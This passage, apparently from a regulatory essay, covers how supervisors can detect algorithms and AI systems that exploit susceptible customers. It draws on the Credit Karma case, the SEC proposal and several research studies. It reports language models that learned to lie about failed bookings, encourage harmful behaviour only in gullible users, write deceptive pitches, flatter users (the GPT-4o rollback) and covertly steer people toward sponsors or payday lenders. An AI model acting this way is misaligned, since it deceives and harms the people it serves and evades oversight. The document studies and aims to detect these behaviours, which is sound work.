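The best-documented use of a firm's own tests is an American credit card case involving Credit Karma. The company's website and app let members monitor their credit scores and show them advertisements for other companies' cards and loans. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, the company held over 2,500 pieces of information on each member. From February 2018 to April 2021, it told members they were "pre-approved" for particular products.

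The card companies had not approved anyone. For many of the offers, they refused almost a third of the members who applied, some because of a bankruptcy or too short a credit history. Each application also triggered a credit check, which in many cases lowered the refused applicant's score. Some of the advertisements said that approval wasn't guaranteed, but added that 90 per cent of pre-approved applicants got the card.

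In an A/B test, Credit Karma told some members that they were "pre-approved" and others that they had "excellent" odds of approval. More people clicked on "pre-approved". The FTC (2022) blacked out the size of the increase in the public version of its complaint.

The FTC also had more traditional evidence, including Credit Karma training materials that warned customer service staff to expect calls from people asking how a lender could have declined them for a pre-approved card. One employee objected that if all a customer had was "a good chance then we should call it that". The FTC alleged that the company had used the term "pre-approved" deliberately, although it could have proved deception without showing this.

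In the model, the true value v was the same for both versions, because they advertised the same card to similar people. "Pre-approved" drew more clicks, probably because it raised b, the value people believed the offer had. The test alone does not prove that they were mistaken, since a short, familiar phrase may attract clicks for other reasons. The refusals provide that evidence by showing that the promise was false for many applicants. The case was about deception rather than targeting, since the FTC did not allege that Credit Karma picked out members who were especially likely to believe the claim.

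Credit Karma settled without admitting or denying the allegations, paid $3 million and agreed not to make misleading claims about approval or the odds of it. Under the FTC's final order of January 2023, it must also create certain records for five years and keep each for five years, including every materially different advertisement, customers' complaints, and any A/B tests, surveys, eye-tracking studies or session recordings that concern approval claims. The company must produce these records within 30 days of a written request from the FTC.

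### What a test log shows

Credit Karma's staff had at least discussed the wording. At another firm, the test log might be the only evidence. Imagine that a lender shows two versions of a loan page to 20,000 randomly chosen visitors each. The numbers are invented:

| | Version A: total cost beside the button | Version B: total cost behind a link |
|---|---|---|
| Loans taken out | 500 | 600 |
| Loans cancelled within 14 days | 25 | 90 |
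| Loans kept | 475 | 510 |

The only goal in the project brief is to "increase completed applications", so the lender adopts version B. No email mentions hiding the cost, and perhaps nobody thought of the change as hiding it. But the log records what the lender tried, what it measured and which version it kept. If the pages differed in nothing else, moving the cost behind a link produced the extra 100 loans, and the lender's rule selected version B because of those loans. Under the EU's AI Act, an authority might want to know whether a manipulative feature contributed to a system's success, and the firm has already run the experiment that would answer this.

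A single test may not show why one page sold more than another. A page that hid the cost may have sold more because it was also shorter. A supervisor can check this by looking at the lender's other tests. If shorter pages sell no better when the cost stays visible, but pages that hide the cost keep selling more, page length probably does not explain the result.

The log does not show intent, and it proves knowledge only if someone read it. But a supervisor applying an effects test may not need to prove either. Under the UK's Consumer Duty, the 90 cancellations would also help show that a reasonable firm would have foreseen the harm.

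### Measures that hide harm

The objective function shows what result a firm rewarded its software for, but not how the software produced that result. "Completed applications" sounds harmless, and most firms have good reason to measure it. The lender in the example might refine this measure by subtracting early cancellations. Version B would still score higher, with 510 loans to 475, because customers who never notice the cost don't cancel.

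"Customer lifetime value" is the profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship. If a card issuer earns most of its profit from people who misjudged the card, an optimiser told to find customers with a high lifetime value would look for more people like them. A supervisor could not tell this from the measure's appealing name, and so has to ask which payments count towards it.

Supervisors can also add measures that the firm left out. Because the lender assigned visitors at random, a supervisor can ask a year later how many people in each group of 20,000 had missed a payment or paid a late fee. The comparison should include all visitors, not only borrowers, because the two pages may have attracted different kinds of borrower. The supervisor should also break down the results by a measure of susceptibility, as the FCA's researchers did with financial literacy.

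### The SEC's proposal

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that used predictive analytics with investors. It would have required each firm to check for itself whether the technology put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, whatever the firm's motive.

The proposal defined a "covered technology" as any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A conflict of interest existed if a firm used such a technology to deal with investors and the technology took the firm's interest into account. The firm then had to determine whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of investors' interests and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. It also had to test each technology before using it and periodically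 afterwards, and keep records of the tests. Firms were not exempt from these duties if their software was too opaque to check.

For example, a broker that earns money on each trade might use software to choose the notifications that lead to the most trades. That would be a conflict of interest even if the staff thought they were only keeping customers informed.

Industry groups objected that the definition covered almost everything. The SEC's own example of what it covered was a spreadsheet model that helps recommend how to divide savings between types of investment. Firms also complained that they could no longer deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it, as existing rules often allow, and some questioned whether the SEC had the legal authority for the rule. The SEC replied that a broad definition would keep up with new technology, and that disclosure works poorly when software deals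 with huge numbers of investors and keeps learning what each one responds to.

The SEC had the better argument about disclosure, because a broker can disclose that it earns money from trades without telling customers that its app has learned when they are most likely to trade. But the industry was right that the proposed rule was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. A narrower rule could have covered only systems that choose what each customer sees and measure success by the firm's revenue or a proxy such as clicks. Even that rule would have caught some harmless practices, because a firm also earns revenue when it sells a good product to someone who needs it.

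The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, after a change of leadership. It said it would publish a new proposal if it decided to regulate in this area again.

### Firms that keep no logs

Credit Karma's A/B test helped the FTC's case, so a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer to test less or delete results sooner. The order against Credit Karma requires the company to keep records of its tests, but not to run any. A supervisor that relies on test logs may find it easier to act against a firm that measured a harm than against one that never tested for it. General record-keeping rules would reduce this problem, especially if supervisors treated a missing log as a failing in itself.

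Where a firm has not run A/B tests, the OSC suggests comparing customers' behaviour before and after a new feature, and thinks this would be almost as valuable as a test. That seems too optimistic. If an app had introduced points in January 2021, just as small investors were rushing to buy shares in the retailer GameStop, its customers would have traded more even if the points had no effect.

The power to demand documents has the same limit. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Such documents could include tests of how a chatbot treats its users, but a company that has never tested whether its chatbot takes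 advantage of people's mistakes will have no results to hand over.

Some optimisers also leave no separate tests to collect, because they continually adjust what each customer sees. Suppose one learns to show a "last chance" loan offer to 90 per cent of customers who have recently missed a bill and 10 per cent of everyone else. Comparing everyone who saw the offer with everyone who did not would confuse the effect of the message with the effect of being short of money. An analyst can correct for this if the firm recorded each customer's chance of seeing the offer. A holdout group would make the comparison simpler. If the firm saved only the latest version of the software, the analyst can see whom it targets now, but not what it tried before or which results led to the current targeting.

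## Experiments in which optimisers learned to exploit people

An optimiser might learn, without being told, to send "last chance" loan offers to people who have just missed a bill, if the tactic is profitable and the system is able to try it. The legal scholar Lauren Willis argued in *Deception by Design* (2020) that software that designs sales material solely to maximise profit will "inevitably" deceive customers if deceiving them is profitable. Researchers have since tested parts of that argument, mostly on simulated users and sometimes on real people.

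### What Willis's argument needs

Willis's argument has three premises: deceiving some customers is profitable, the firm rewards the system only for profit, and the system can try many versions of a message and keep whatever works.

A firm can raise sales through deception and still lose money if enough customers demand refunds, leave or sue. Willis thinks the law adds little to that cost, because enforcement agencies are short of resources, penalties are small, victims under-report, and the fine print often stops them from suing. An optimiser keeps the version that scores best, so it will keep a profitable deceptive page only if that page beats the best honest one, at least for some customers, within the period that the firm measures. For example, a lender that scores its pages on the day of sale doesn't count the angry customers who leave a year later.

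Few firms reward only profit. Most have compliance rules, and some filter their software's output. These limits weaken the argument only if they cover the kind of deception the system finds. A list of banned phrases won't stop the system from showing a true but misleading sentence to the people most likely to misread it.

An optimiser that chooses among five headlines written by staff can deceive people only if one of the five is deceptive. Generative AI removes that limit by writing new ones. The optimiser also needs enough customers to learn from. Suppose 10 per cent of visitors buy, and a deceptive page raises that to 20 per cent among the 2 per cent of visitors who are susceptible, without affecting anyone else. The overall share who buy rises only to 10.2 per cent, so an optimiser that cannot identify susceptible visitors needs roughly 360,000 visitors per version for an 80 per cent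 chance of detecting the difference. One that can identify them needs about 200 susceptible visitors per version. Personal data therefore makes it easier for an optimiser to discover how to exploit people, as well as to target them.

When all these conditions hold, deception is likely but not inevitable, because an optimiser may settle on an honest version that sells just as well.

### Her obstacles to proof and her remedies

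Willis worried mainly that nobody could prove such deception in court. Most American laws against deceptive practices do not require intent, but lawyers often rely on testimony or business records that show intent, and a machine provides neither.

Lawyers also usually prove deception by asking how a reasonable person would read one advertisement, or by testing it on a sample of consumers. Neither method works when a firm fits each message to a tiny group and sends it when they are most likely to respond, because nobody can find matching test subjects or recreate the moment. A firm may also use thousands of versions, too many for experts to analyse even a representative sample. This last problem has probably shrunk since 2020, because language models can now process thousands of pages cheaply, but they cannot be used to establish what a particular customer understood.

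She proposed two changes that courts could make without new legislation. The first is to presume, when customers bought something while holding false beliefs about material facts, that the business that profited caused those beliefs, unless the business could show that they came from somewhere else. The second is to treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused the confusion. Under either change, an agency would study what customers believed instead of searching for the message that misled them. Firms would then have a reason to make their software produce accurate beliefs and to seek profit within that constraint.

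The unfairness rule suits exploitation better because it also covers customers' mistakes that the firm didn't cause, as the CFPB's 2023 reading of "abusive" did. But courts would have to decide how much confusion is too much. Some costly mistakes also aren't about facts in the ordinary sense. Someone who joins a health club expecting to go every week may understand the contract and be wrong only about their own habits. Willis limited her article to deception because she saw no agreement on where fair persuasion becomes manipulation.

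### Steering real people in simple games

By 2020 there was some evidence that software could find people's weaknesses without a programmer describing them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a small neural network to predict how people behave in a simple game. They then had a second system, the "adversary", play against that network many thousands of times, which would have been impractical with human players. Finally, they tested the adversary against people recruited online.

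In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever the one they picked showed a smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make players prefer one particular square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each, so an auditor who only counted rewards would have found no difference between the squares. Players picked the target square 70 per cent of the time. The adversary had learned to put rewards behind the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen.

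In another game, players had to press a key for most symbols and hold back for a few rare ones. By rearranging the order of the symbols, the adversary raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds, although it received no data on how each player was doing. In the last game, which was about trust, players could hand over money, which the researchers tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. When the researchers set it to earn as much as possible, it made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. When they set it to equalise earnings, it narrowed the gap between its earnings and the players'.

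The participants were real people, but they played for cents, and the researchers had chosen the adversary's goal. The experiments show that a system can learn to manipulate people when its goal rewards doing so, which is a smaller claim than Willis's. They also give some support to her point about test subjects, by suggesting that tactics that fit one kind of decision-maker may have little effect on another. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data, it steered their model of human players to the target 58 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the adversary trained on that model.

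### A language model that singled out gullible users

Language models can be given a more ordinary goal, the approval of their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to earn thumbs-up ratings and avoid thumbs-down ones from users played by other language models.

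The trained model behaved badly in several settings. When its booking tool failed, for example, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and rated good news more highly.

In the most relevant experiment, simulated users talked to the chatbot about personal problems, such as the temptation to take drugs. In one version, only 2 per cent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the rest preferred sound advice. A short background note implied that users in the small group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the small group while still giving everyone else sound advice.

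Williams and colleagues then ran what amounts to a matched test, giving the model two almost identical conversations in which only the user's character differed. The model encouraged the gullible user but not the independent one. They report that it still learned to target gullible users when the notes did not describe them as gullible. This is very close to exploitative targeting, with ratings in place of money. In its AI Act guidelines, the European Commission anticipates manipulation learned in this way.

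Standard benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, mostly missed the problem. Scores often barely moved even when every user in training had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2 per cent had done so, the scores were no different from those of the original model. The benchmark questions probably lacked the cues that set off the harmful advice.

Attempts to fix the model had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the fix had worked. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned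 to talk users out of travelling instead.

When allowed to write out its reasoning before answering, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it often seemed willing to manipulate them for that supposed benefit. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so a supervisor should not give it the same weight as an employee's private email.

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful advice. They therefore assumed Willis's first premise, that exploitation is profitable, and tested only whether the model would learn to exploit users. It did, as did Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, several times the size of the Llama model. The study did not measure how often real users reward advice that harms them.

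### Models trained to win sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write pitches that would sell electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They then used another language model, GPT-4o, to check new pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. For instance, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

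The abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The sales figure means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.3 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The deception figure is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

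That rise could easily be noise. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times on each model, and in two of the three runs it flagged exactly 2.54 per cent of pitches for both the trained and the untrained Llama. They also repeated the whole experiment with simulated customers described by age, education and income instead of by a biography. With text feedback, the results were:

| Model and simulated customers | Comparisons won by the trained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
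|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biographies | 56% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 57% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, biographies | 51% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 58% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Llama with demographic profiles is the strongest case of sales and deception rising together. Qwen gained the most sales with the same customers but became barely more deceptive, so a model can learn to sell more without misleading people more often.

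Deception can explain only a small part of the extra sales. Even if every misleading pitch from the first Llama model had won its comparison, instead of about half, the model's win rate would have risen by only 1.3 percentage points, and the actual gain was about 6. A firm could probably have removed those pitches at little cost. The models' false claims are still worrying, because the researchers had told them to be truthful.

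The study used real people only at the end, when they compared pairs of product descriptions. In 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, they said the trained Llama's version would make them more likely to buy, which closely matches the simulation. They did not buy anything. Each pitch was also the same for every customer, so the study does not cover targeting.

### A chatbot update that users liked

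Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

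OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, the model did well in automated evaluations, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. A small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the results from users were favourable. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

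The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. Any flattery that raised ratings in training would also raise them in the test. Firms make a similar mistake when they treat conversion rates as a sign of good customer outcomes.

This case involves a deployed product with real users, so it shows more persuasively than a simulation that optimising for approval can make advice worse without anyone planning it. But OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people, and the model was not selling anything.

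### Chatbots told to promote a sponsor

In 2026 researchers studied chatbots that recommend products for money. These studies measure how well a model can steer people when told to, so they don't show whether it would learn to do so without being told.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book. They picked a fifth of the books at random and marked them as sponsored, so those books were no better or worse on average than the others. Among people who used a search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book. The figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8 per cent, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, it rose to 61.2 per cent. Results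 did not differ significantly between the five models they tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share of people the chatbot persuaded only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. In another group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. It persuaded fewer people in that group, 40.7 per cent, but only 14.6 per cent of participants noticed any bias.

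The chatbots seldom invented facts, so a law against false statements would cover very little of what they did. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way.

The evidence that the steering hurt anyone is weaker. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept the book about as often as the rest. About 5 percentage points fewer kept it after they learned which books were sponsored. Choosing a mediocre novel also does little harm. In finance, the seller of the worst product may pay the most for a recommendation, as Indian insurers did through commissions on savings policies.

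One experiment did involve harmful loans. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which a chatbot is told to promote three sponsors. Here the sponsors were payday lenders, and a simulated user said they were in financial distress. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and ten models that anyone can download did so in 958 of 1,000.

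The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, which would also count a reply that warned against payday loans. They checked 30 replies and put such errors below 2 per cent, but even if a sample of 30 contained no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Even after a correction of that size, the models promoted the lenders in the great majority of trials. Every user in the experiment was in distress, so the results cannot show whether the models would have treated other people differently.

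Maier and colleagues also found that users could largely avoid a milder problem by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Without that request, the ten downloadable models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price of the alternative, in 46.9 per cent of trials. The request cut this to 1.0 per cent, but the customers who most need such a table are probably the least likely to ask for it.

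If a lender gave its chatbot instructions like these, a supervisor could demand a copy, which would be good evidence of purpose. But if a model learned the same behaviour from sales data, its instructions might contain nothing exploitative.

### A trained sales agent with real customers

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) comes closest to testing such a model in a real market. Tannenbaum's company trained a sales agent, Javo, on 4.6 million commercial conversations, favouring replies after which customers said they wanted to buy, made a booking or left their details. Another 34,000 examples taught the agent not to invent discounts or make claims missing from the seller's catalogue.

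From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, an agent called Javo, or an agent based on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could instead chat with human staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent compared with no agent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Customers who saw Javo returned 4.0 per cent of orders, compared with 4.1 per cent without an agent, and they did not cancel or complain more often. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56 per cent for the GPT-5.2 agent.

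This is some evidence that exploitation is not inevitable. Javo had learned from sales, but its developers had also trained it to respect limits, and it sold more without any visible rise in average harm. The limits seem to have reduced its sales performance only slightly. A version trained without them scored 7.13 out of 10 on a simulated sales test, and the version with them scored 7.01.

But the averages could hide targeting. Suppose 2 per cent of buyers were susceptible and the agent doubled their return rate from 4 to 8 per cent. The overall return rate would rise by only 0.08 percentage points, and the trial would have raised a concern only if it could not rule out a rise of 0.5 points. Buyers who still overrated a product would not have returned it. Tannenbaum, who runs the company that sells Javo, did not compare results for more and less susceptible customers, but reports that it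 did not ask for or infer a visitor's age, health or financial hardship.

Only three of the 100 sites offered financial advice. On those sites, the agent could explain services and book consultations but could not recommend products or investments. The trial therefore provides no evidence about how a sales-trained agent would sell loans or insurance.

No public study or enforcement case appears to have shown that a deployed financial system learned by itself to exploit susceptible customers. Facebook's delivery of deceptive advertisements to older people comes close, but the research on it did not measure losses. The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders usually cannot run the experiment that would reveal one, and a lender that found exploitation in its own system would have little reason to publish the result.

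## How each method would fare against an AI system that exploits a few users

An invented example, tidier than real results would be, gives a rough idea of how well supervisors' usual methods would detect such a system. A lender has 1,000,000 customers and uses an optimiser to decide who receives which credit offer and when. The optimiser has learned that 2 per cent of customers will accept an overpriced loan if the offer arrives at a bad moment. These 20,000 people lose £300 each, or £6 million in total, and nobody else loses anything. Customers' results also vary for ordinary reasons, such as how much they borrow and how soon they repay. The standard deviation is £400, so about two-thirds of customers end up within £400 of the average.

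### Mystery shops, averages and complaints

Suppose the supervisor sends mystery shoppers who resemble a random sample of the lender's customers. Each shop has a 98 per cent chance of missing the exploited group. The chance that n shops all miss it is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of meeting at least one exploited case is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

With 149 mystery shops, the chance of encountering at least one exploited case is 95 per cent. The FSA made 231 visits in its 2012 review of investment advice but spread them over six firms, or about 38 each. At this lender, 38 shops would give only a slightly better than even chance of encountering an exploited case.

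The supervisor probably wouldn't recognise the case anyway. A shopper who receives the overpriced offer has no other offer to compare it with. Following the loan to its end would not settle the matter, because about 23 per cent of ordinary customers do at least £300 worse than average by chance. A random sample would contain about eleven ordinary customers with results that bad for every exploited one. The figure of 149 is also optimistic, since a shopper posing as a new customer has no payment history for the optimiser to react to.

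The supervisor could instead compare average results. The exploitation moves the lender's average by 2 per cent of £300, or £6. The usual formula for the number of customers needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 sets the detection power at 80 per cent. With s = £400 and d = £6, the supervisor needs about 70,000 customers per group.

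A lender this large has enough customers, but the supervisor also needs something to compare them with. Another lender's average could easily differ by £6 because its customers are slightly older or borrow slightly more, and more data would not remove that difference.

The lender's 20,000 victims would file only 7 to 14 complaints at the rates in Raval's two largest cases, which were 0.35 and 0.70 complaints per 1,000 victims. If the lender normally receives 200 complaints a year, the total typically varies by about 14 in either direction by chance, so the increase would not stand out.

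The true number could be higher, because the losses in those two cases were under $100 and people tend to complain more about larger losses. But that tendency applies only to borrowers who realise that they overpaid.

### Finding the right customers to compare

If the supervisor knows who the susceptible customers are, it can compare them with others who have similar needs, and d rises from £6 to £300. The formula then gives 28 customers per group. This is 2,500 times fewer than the supervisor would otherwise need, because d is 50 times larger and the formula divides by d squared.

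Even a rough clue helps a great deal. Suppose the supervisor suspects people who recently missed a bill, and the system exploits only some of them:

| Share of the suspected group that the system exploits | Average loss in the group | Customers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no better than a random sample) | £6 | 70,000 |
| 10% | £30 | 2,800 |
| 30% | £90 | 310 |
| 100% | £300 | 28 |

Finding the susceptible group therefore matters far more than collecting a larger sample. A supervisor with a good guess about which users are susceptible can do better with a few hundred records than a supervisor without one can do with every account in the market.

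A supervisor without a good guess about which customers are being exploited can search for them. Suppose it holds 20 yes-or-no facts about each customer, such as whether they are over 65 or have missed a bill. These define 40 groups using one fact at a time and another 760 using two, or 800 groups in total. If the lender is exploiting nobody and the supervisor tests every group at the 5 per cent level, it should still expect about 40 false alarms.

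A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. This makes each test much stricter. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 4.00, so the supervisor needs 84 customers per group instead of 28. With a million candidate groups, it would need only 141.

So the correction adds little to the number of customers the supervisor needs, provided that one of the candidate groups closely matches the people whom the system exploits. But if the system exploits only one in ten members of the best-matching group, the supervisor needs a hundred times as many customers as with a close match, or about 8,300 per group with the correction for 800 tests. Many groups defined by two facts will have fewer members than that.

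Another way to avoid false alarms is to split the records in half at random. The supervisor can search one half freely, pick the most suspicious group, and test only that group on the other half. This also protects the supervisor from the charge that it kept searching until it found a bad number.

### A trait the supervisor does not record

Suppose the optimiser picks out customers who open the lender's app between two and four in the morning. The supervisor has customers' ages, incomes and payment records, but not when they used the app. If these night-time users are equally common in every age and income group, they make up about 2 per cent of each of the 800 groups. Splitting the data then only reduces the number of customers in each comparison.

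This is a realistic problem, because firms hold data that a supervisor would probably not think to request. *Algorithms* (2021), a paper by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites a 2016 remark by Uber's head of economic research that people were more likely to accept higher "surge" prices when their phone was almost out of battery. An optimiser with access to battery levels could learn the same pattern, though the remark does not show that Uber used them to set prices. The CMA also notes that customers often do not know that a firm has sorted them into segments, or which segment they are in, so they cannot tell the supervisor.

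Some recorded facts may still be loosely related to the hidden trait. For example, 3 per cent of customers with young children might be awake and exploited, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. The averages for the two groups would then differ by only £3, and the supervisor would need about 280,000 customers in each group to detect the difference. In practice, the supervisor has to find a method that does not depend on knowing the trait, or get data on the trait from the firm.

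### Holdout groups

A holdout group makes it possible to measure harm without knowing who suffers it. The lender randomly chooses 50,000 customers, sends them its standard offers, and lets the optimiser deal with the other 950,000. Sleepless people are about equally common in both groups, so any difference in average results larger than chance would explain comes from the optimiser.

The £6 difference is still small, but the supervisor would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. A holdout of 36,000 would be enough for an 80 per cent chance. Two equal groups would need 70,000 people each, but the holdout can be about half that size because the second group is very large.

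The CMA thought a randomised trial might be the most effective way to audit many automated decisions. It noted that online companies already run many such trials and could probably support one for a regulator, or hand over the results of an old one.

A holdout also suits a system that keeps changing. If the optimiser targets sleepless customers in March and recently bereaved ones in April, the supervisor need not identify either tactic, because the comparison measures the combined effect of everything the system did over the period.

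A holdout could miss the exploitation in at least three ways. The trial may end too soon, since a borrower can take years to lose £300 on a loan. The standard offers may be exploitative too, for example if the lender's "standard" page is one that the optimiser picked last year. Other customers' gains may also offset the harm in the average. If the optimiser saved each of the other 980,000 customers about £6, the two averages would be equal even though 20,000 people had lost £300 each.

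That last possibility is plausible, since Bar-Gill and Sunstein expect algorithms to help some customers and harm others. The supervisor should therefore also break down the results by group. A holdout of 50,000 would contain about 1,000 of the susceptible customers, which is more than enough if the supervisor can identify them.

### Asking buyers what they believe

Surveys can measure b, customers' belief about a product's value, which accounts and price data leave out. A supervisor could order a lender to supply contact details for a random sample of recent borrowers, ask them what they expect the loan to cost in total and what happens if they pay late, and check their answers against the contracts. It should ask soon after the sale, before a surprising bill changes what borrowers remember believing.

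Suppose the system exploits 2 per cent of the buyers in the sample, and that all of these buyers and 10 per cent of the others misjudge the cost. Then 11.8 per cent of buyers misjudge it, compared with 10 per cent of similar buyers in a holdout group. The supervisor needs about 4,700 answers from each group to detect that difference with 80 per cent power. This is far fewer than the 70,000 customers it needs when it compares losses, because yes-or-no answers about the cost vary less for unrelated reasons than the amounts people lose.

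The survey also shows which people were mistaken, so the supervisor can look at what they have in common and which offers they received. This may be the quickest way to find a trait that the supervisor did not think to record.

The main weakness of a survey is that susceptible people may be less likely to answer. If they respond half as often as everyone else, the supervisor needs about 18,000 answers per group instead of 4,700. Without a holdout group, a survey also shows only that people were mistaken, not whether the optimiser contributed. That might not matter under an unfairness test like the one Willis proposed, which covers profit from confusion whatever its cause.

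Firms could do much of this themselves. The FCA surveyed 38 firms in September 2025 for a report on customers' understanding, according to Forvis Mazars' *FCA consumer understanding*. Financial Institutions News reports that the better firms tested whether people understood their promotions, while others did limited or no testing.

### Automated testers

A supervisor can also use software to pose as customers. The CMA describes one tool, AdFisher, that builds simulated browsing histories for people of different ages and sexes and compares the advertisements each receives. The same approach could work for loan quotes or a lender's chatbot, with personas that differ in how confused, hurried or short of money they seem.

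Such a test can use matched pairs of personas that ask for the same loan at the same moment. This removes most of the £400 variation, which comes largely from what customers borrow and do afterwards. If the lender's system always gives the same answer to the same request, a single pair can reveal a difference. If its answers vary, as a chatbot's do, the supervisor should also run pairs of identical personas to see how much the answers differ by chance.

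Software can test many more combinations of traits than people can. Three traits with ten possible values each make 1,000 personas. The FSA's 231 visits took about six months, but a program could probably finish 1,000 chats in a day and repeat them every week.

An invented persona has only the traits that somebody gave it. The CMA warned that simulated people are not the same as real consumers, whose histories may differ in ways that affect the algorithm. For example, a persona that always logs in at noon would never receive an offer made only at night. A supervisor that thinks of this can vary the login time, but a missed bill or five years of spending is harder to fake at a lender that checks credit records.

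With the firm's help, an auditor could get round this by running a copy of the lender's system on real customers' records, changing one item at a time, and seeing whether the offer changes. The CMA suggested that a third party could host the system in a protected environment, so that the auditor could test it without seeing the code or the customers' data, though it said the technology needed more work.

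### Logs and objective functions

The quickest way to learn which traits the system uses is to get them from the firm. For each customer, a good log records the data the optimiser had (including login times), the offer it chose and the probability of that offer. The supervisor can then search the same variables as the optimiser. A million tests require only 141 customers per group, so the number of variables is not much of an obstacle.

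The log may also contain the score that an optimiser usually calculates for each customer, such as how much an offer is likely to raise the chance of a sale. The exploited customers should have high scores, because their susceptibility makes the offer work. The supervisor can therefore use the scores to look for them, even if nobody understands what they have in common. Suppose that the 50,000 customers with the highest scores include 15,000 of the 20,000 exploited ones. Exploited customers then make up 30 per cent of that group, so the supervisor needs only about 310 customers from it and 310 comparable ones from a holdout group.

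High scorers will also include people who need a loan and had not yet applied, so the supervisor has to check their results or beliefs before concluding anything from the ranking.

According to the CMA, an auditor should ask for documents on the system's purpose and design, including the function the firm maximised in training, before inspecting its data or code. If the lender's function counts interest and late fees as gains but leaves out customers' losses, the supervisor has a reason to look further. The code is usually less useful, because complex software is extremely difficult to review by hand and some algorithms do harm only when combined with particular data.

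Authorities have done detailed work of this kind. The European Commission analysed 1.7 billion search queries in its case about Google's shopping service, and simulated swapping the order of results to see whether clicks changed. In a case against the hotel-comparison site Trivago, Australia's competition authority had experts examine the code and its input and output data.

Conduct supervisors are better placed to do this than academics or journalists. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outside auditors of AI often struggle to get. But it also found that public inspectors, who are short of staff, tend to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk. With only 7 to 14 complaints against the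 lender, a supervisor might never ask for its logs.

### Automated audits of language models

If the lender sells through a chatbot, a supervisor could use another language model to question it. Researchers have measured how well this works by training models to have a hidden behavior and having an automated investigator look for it.

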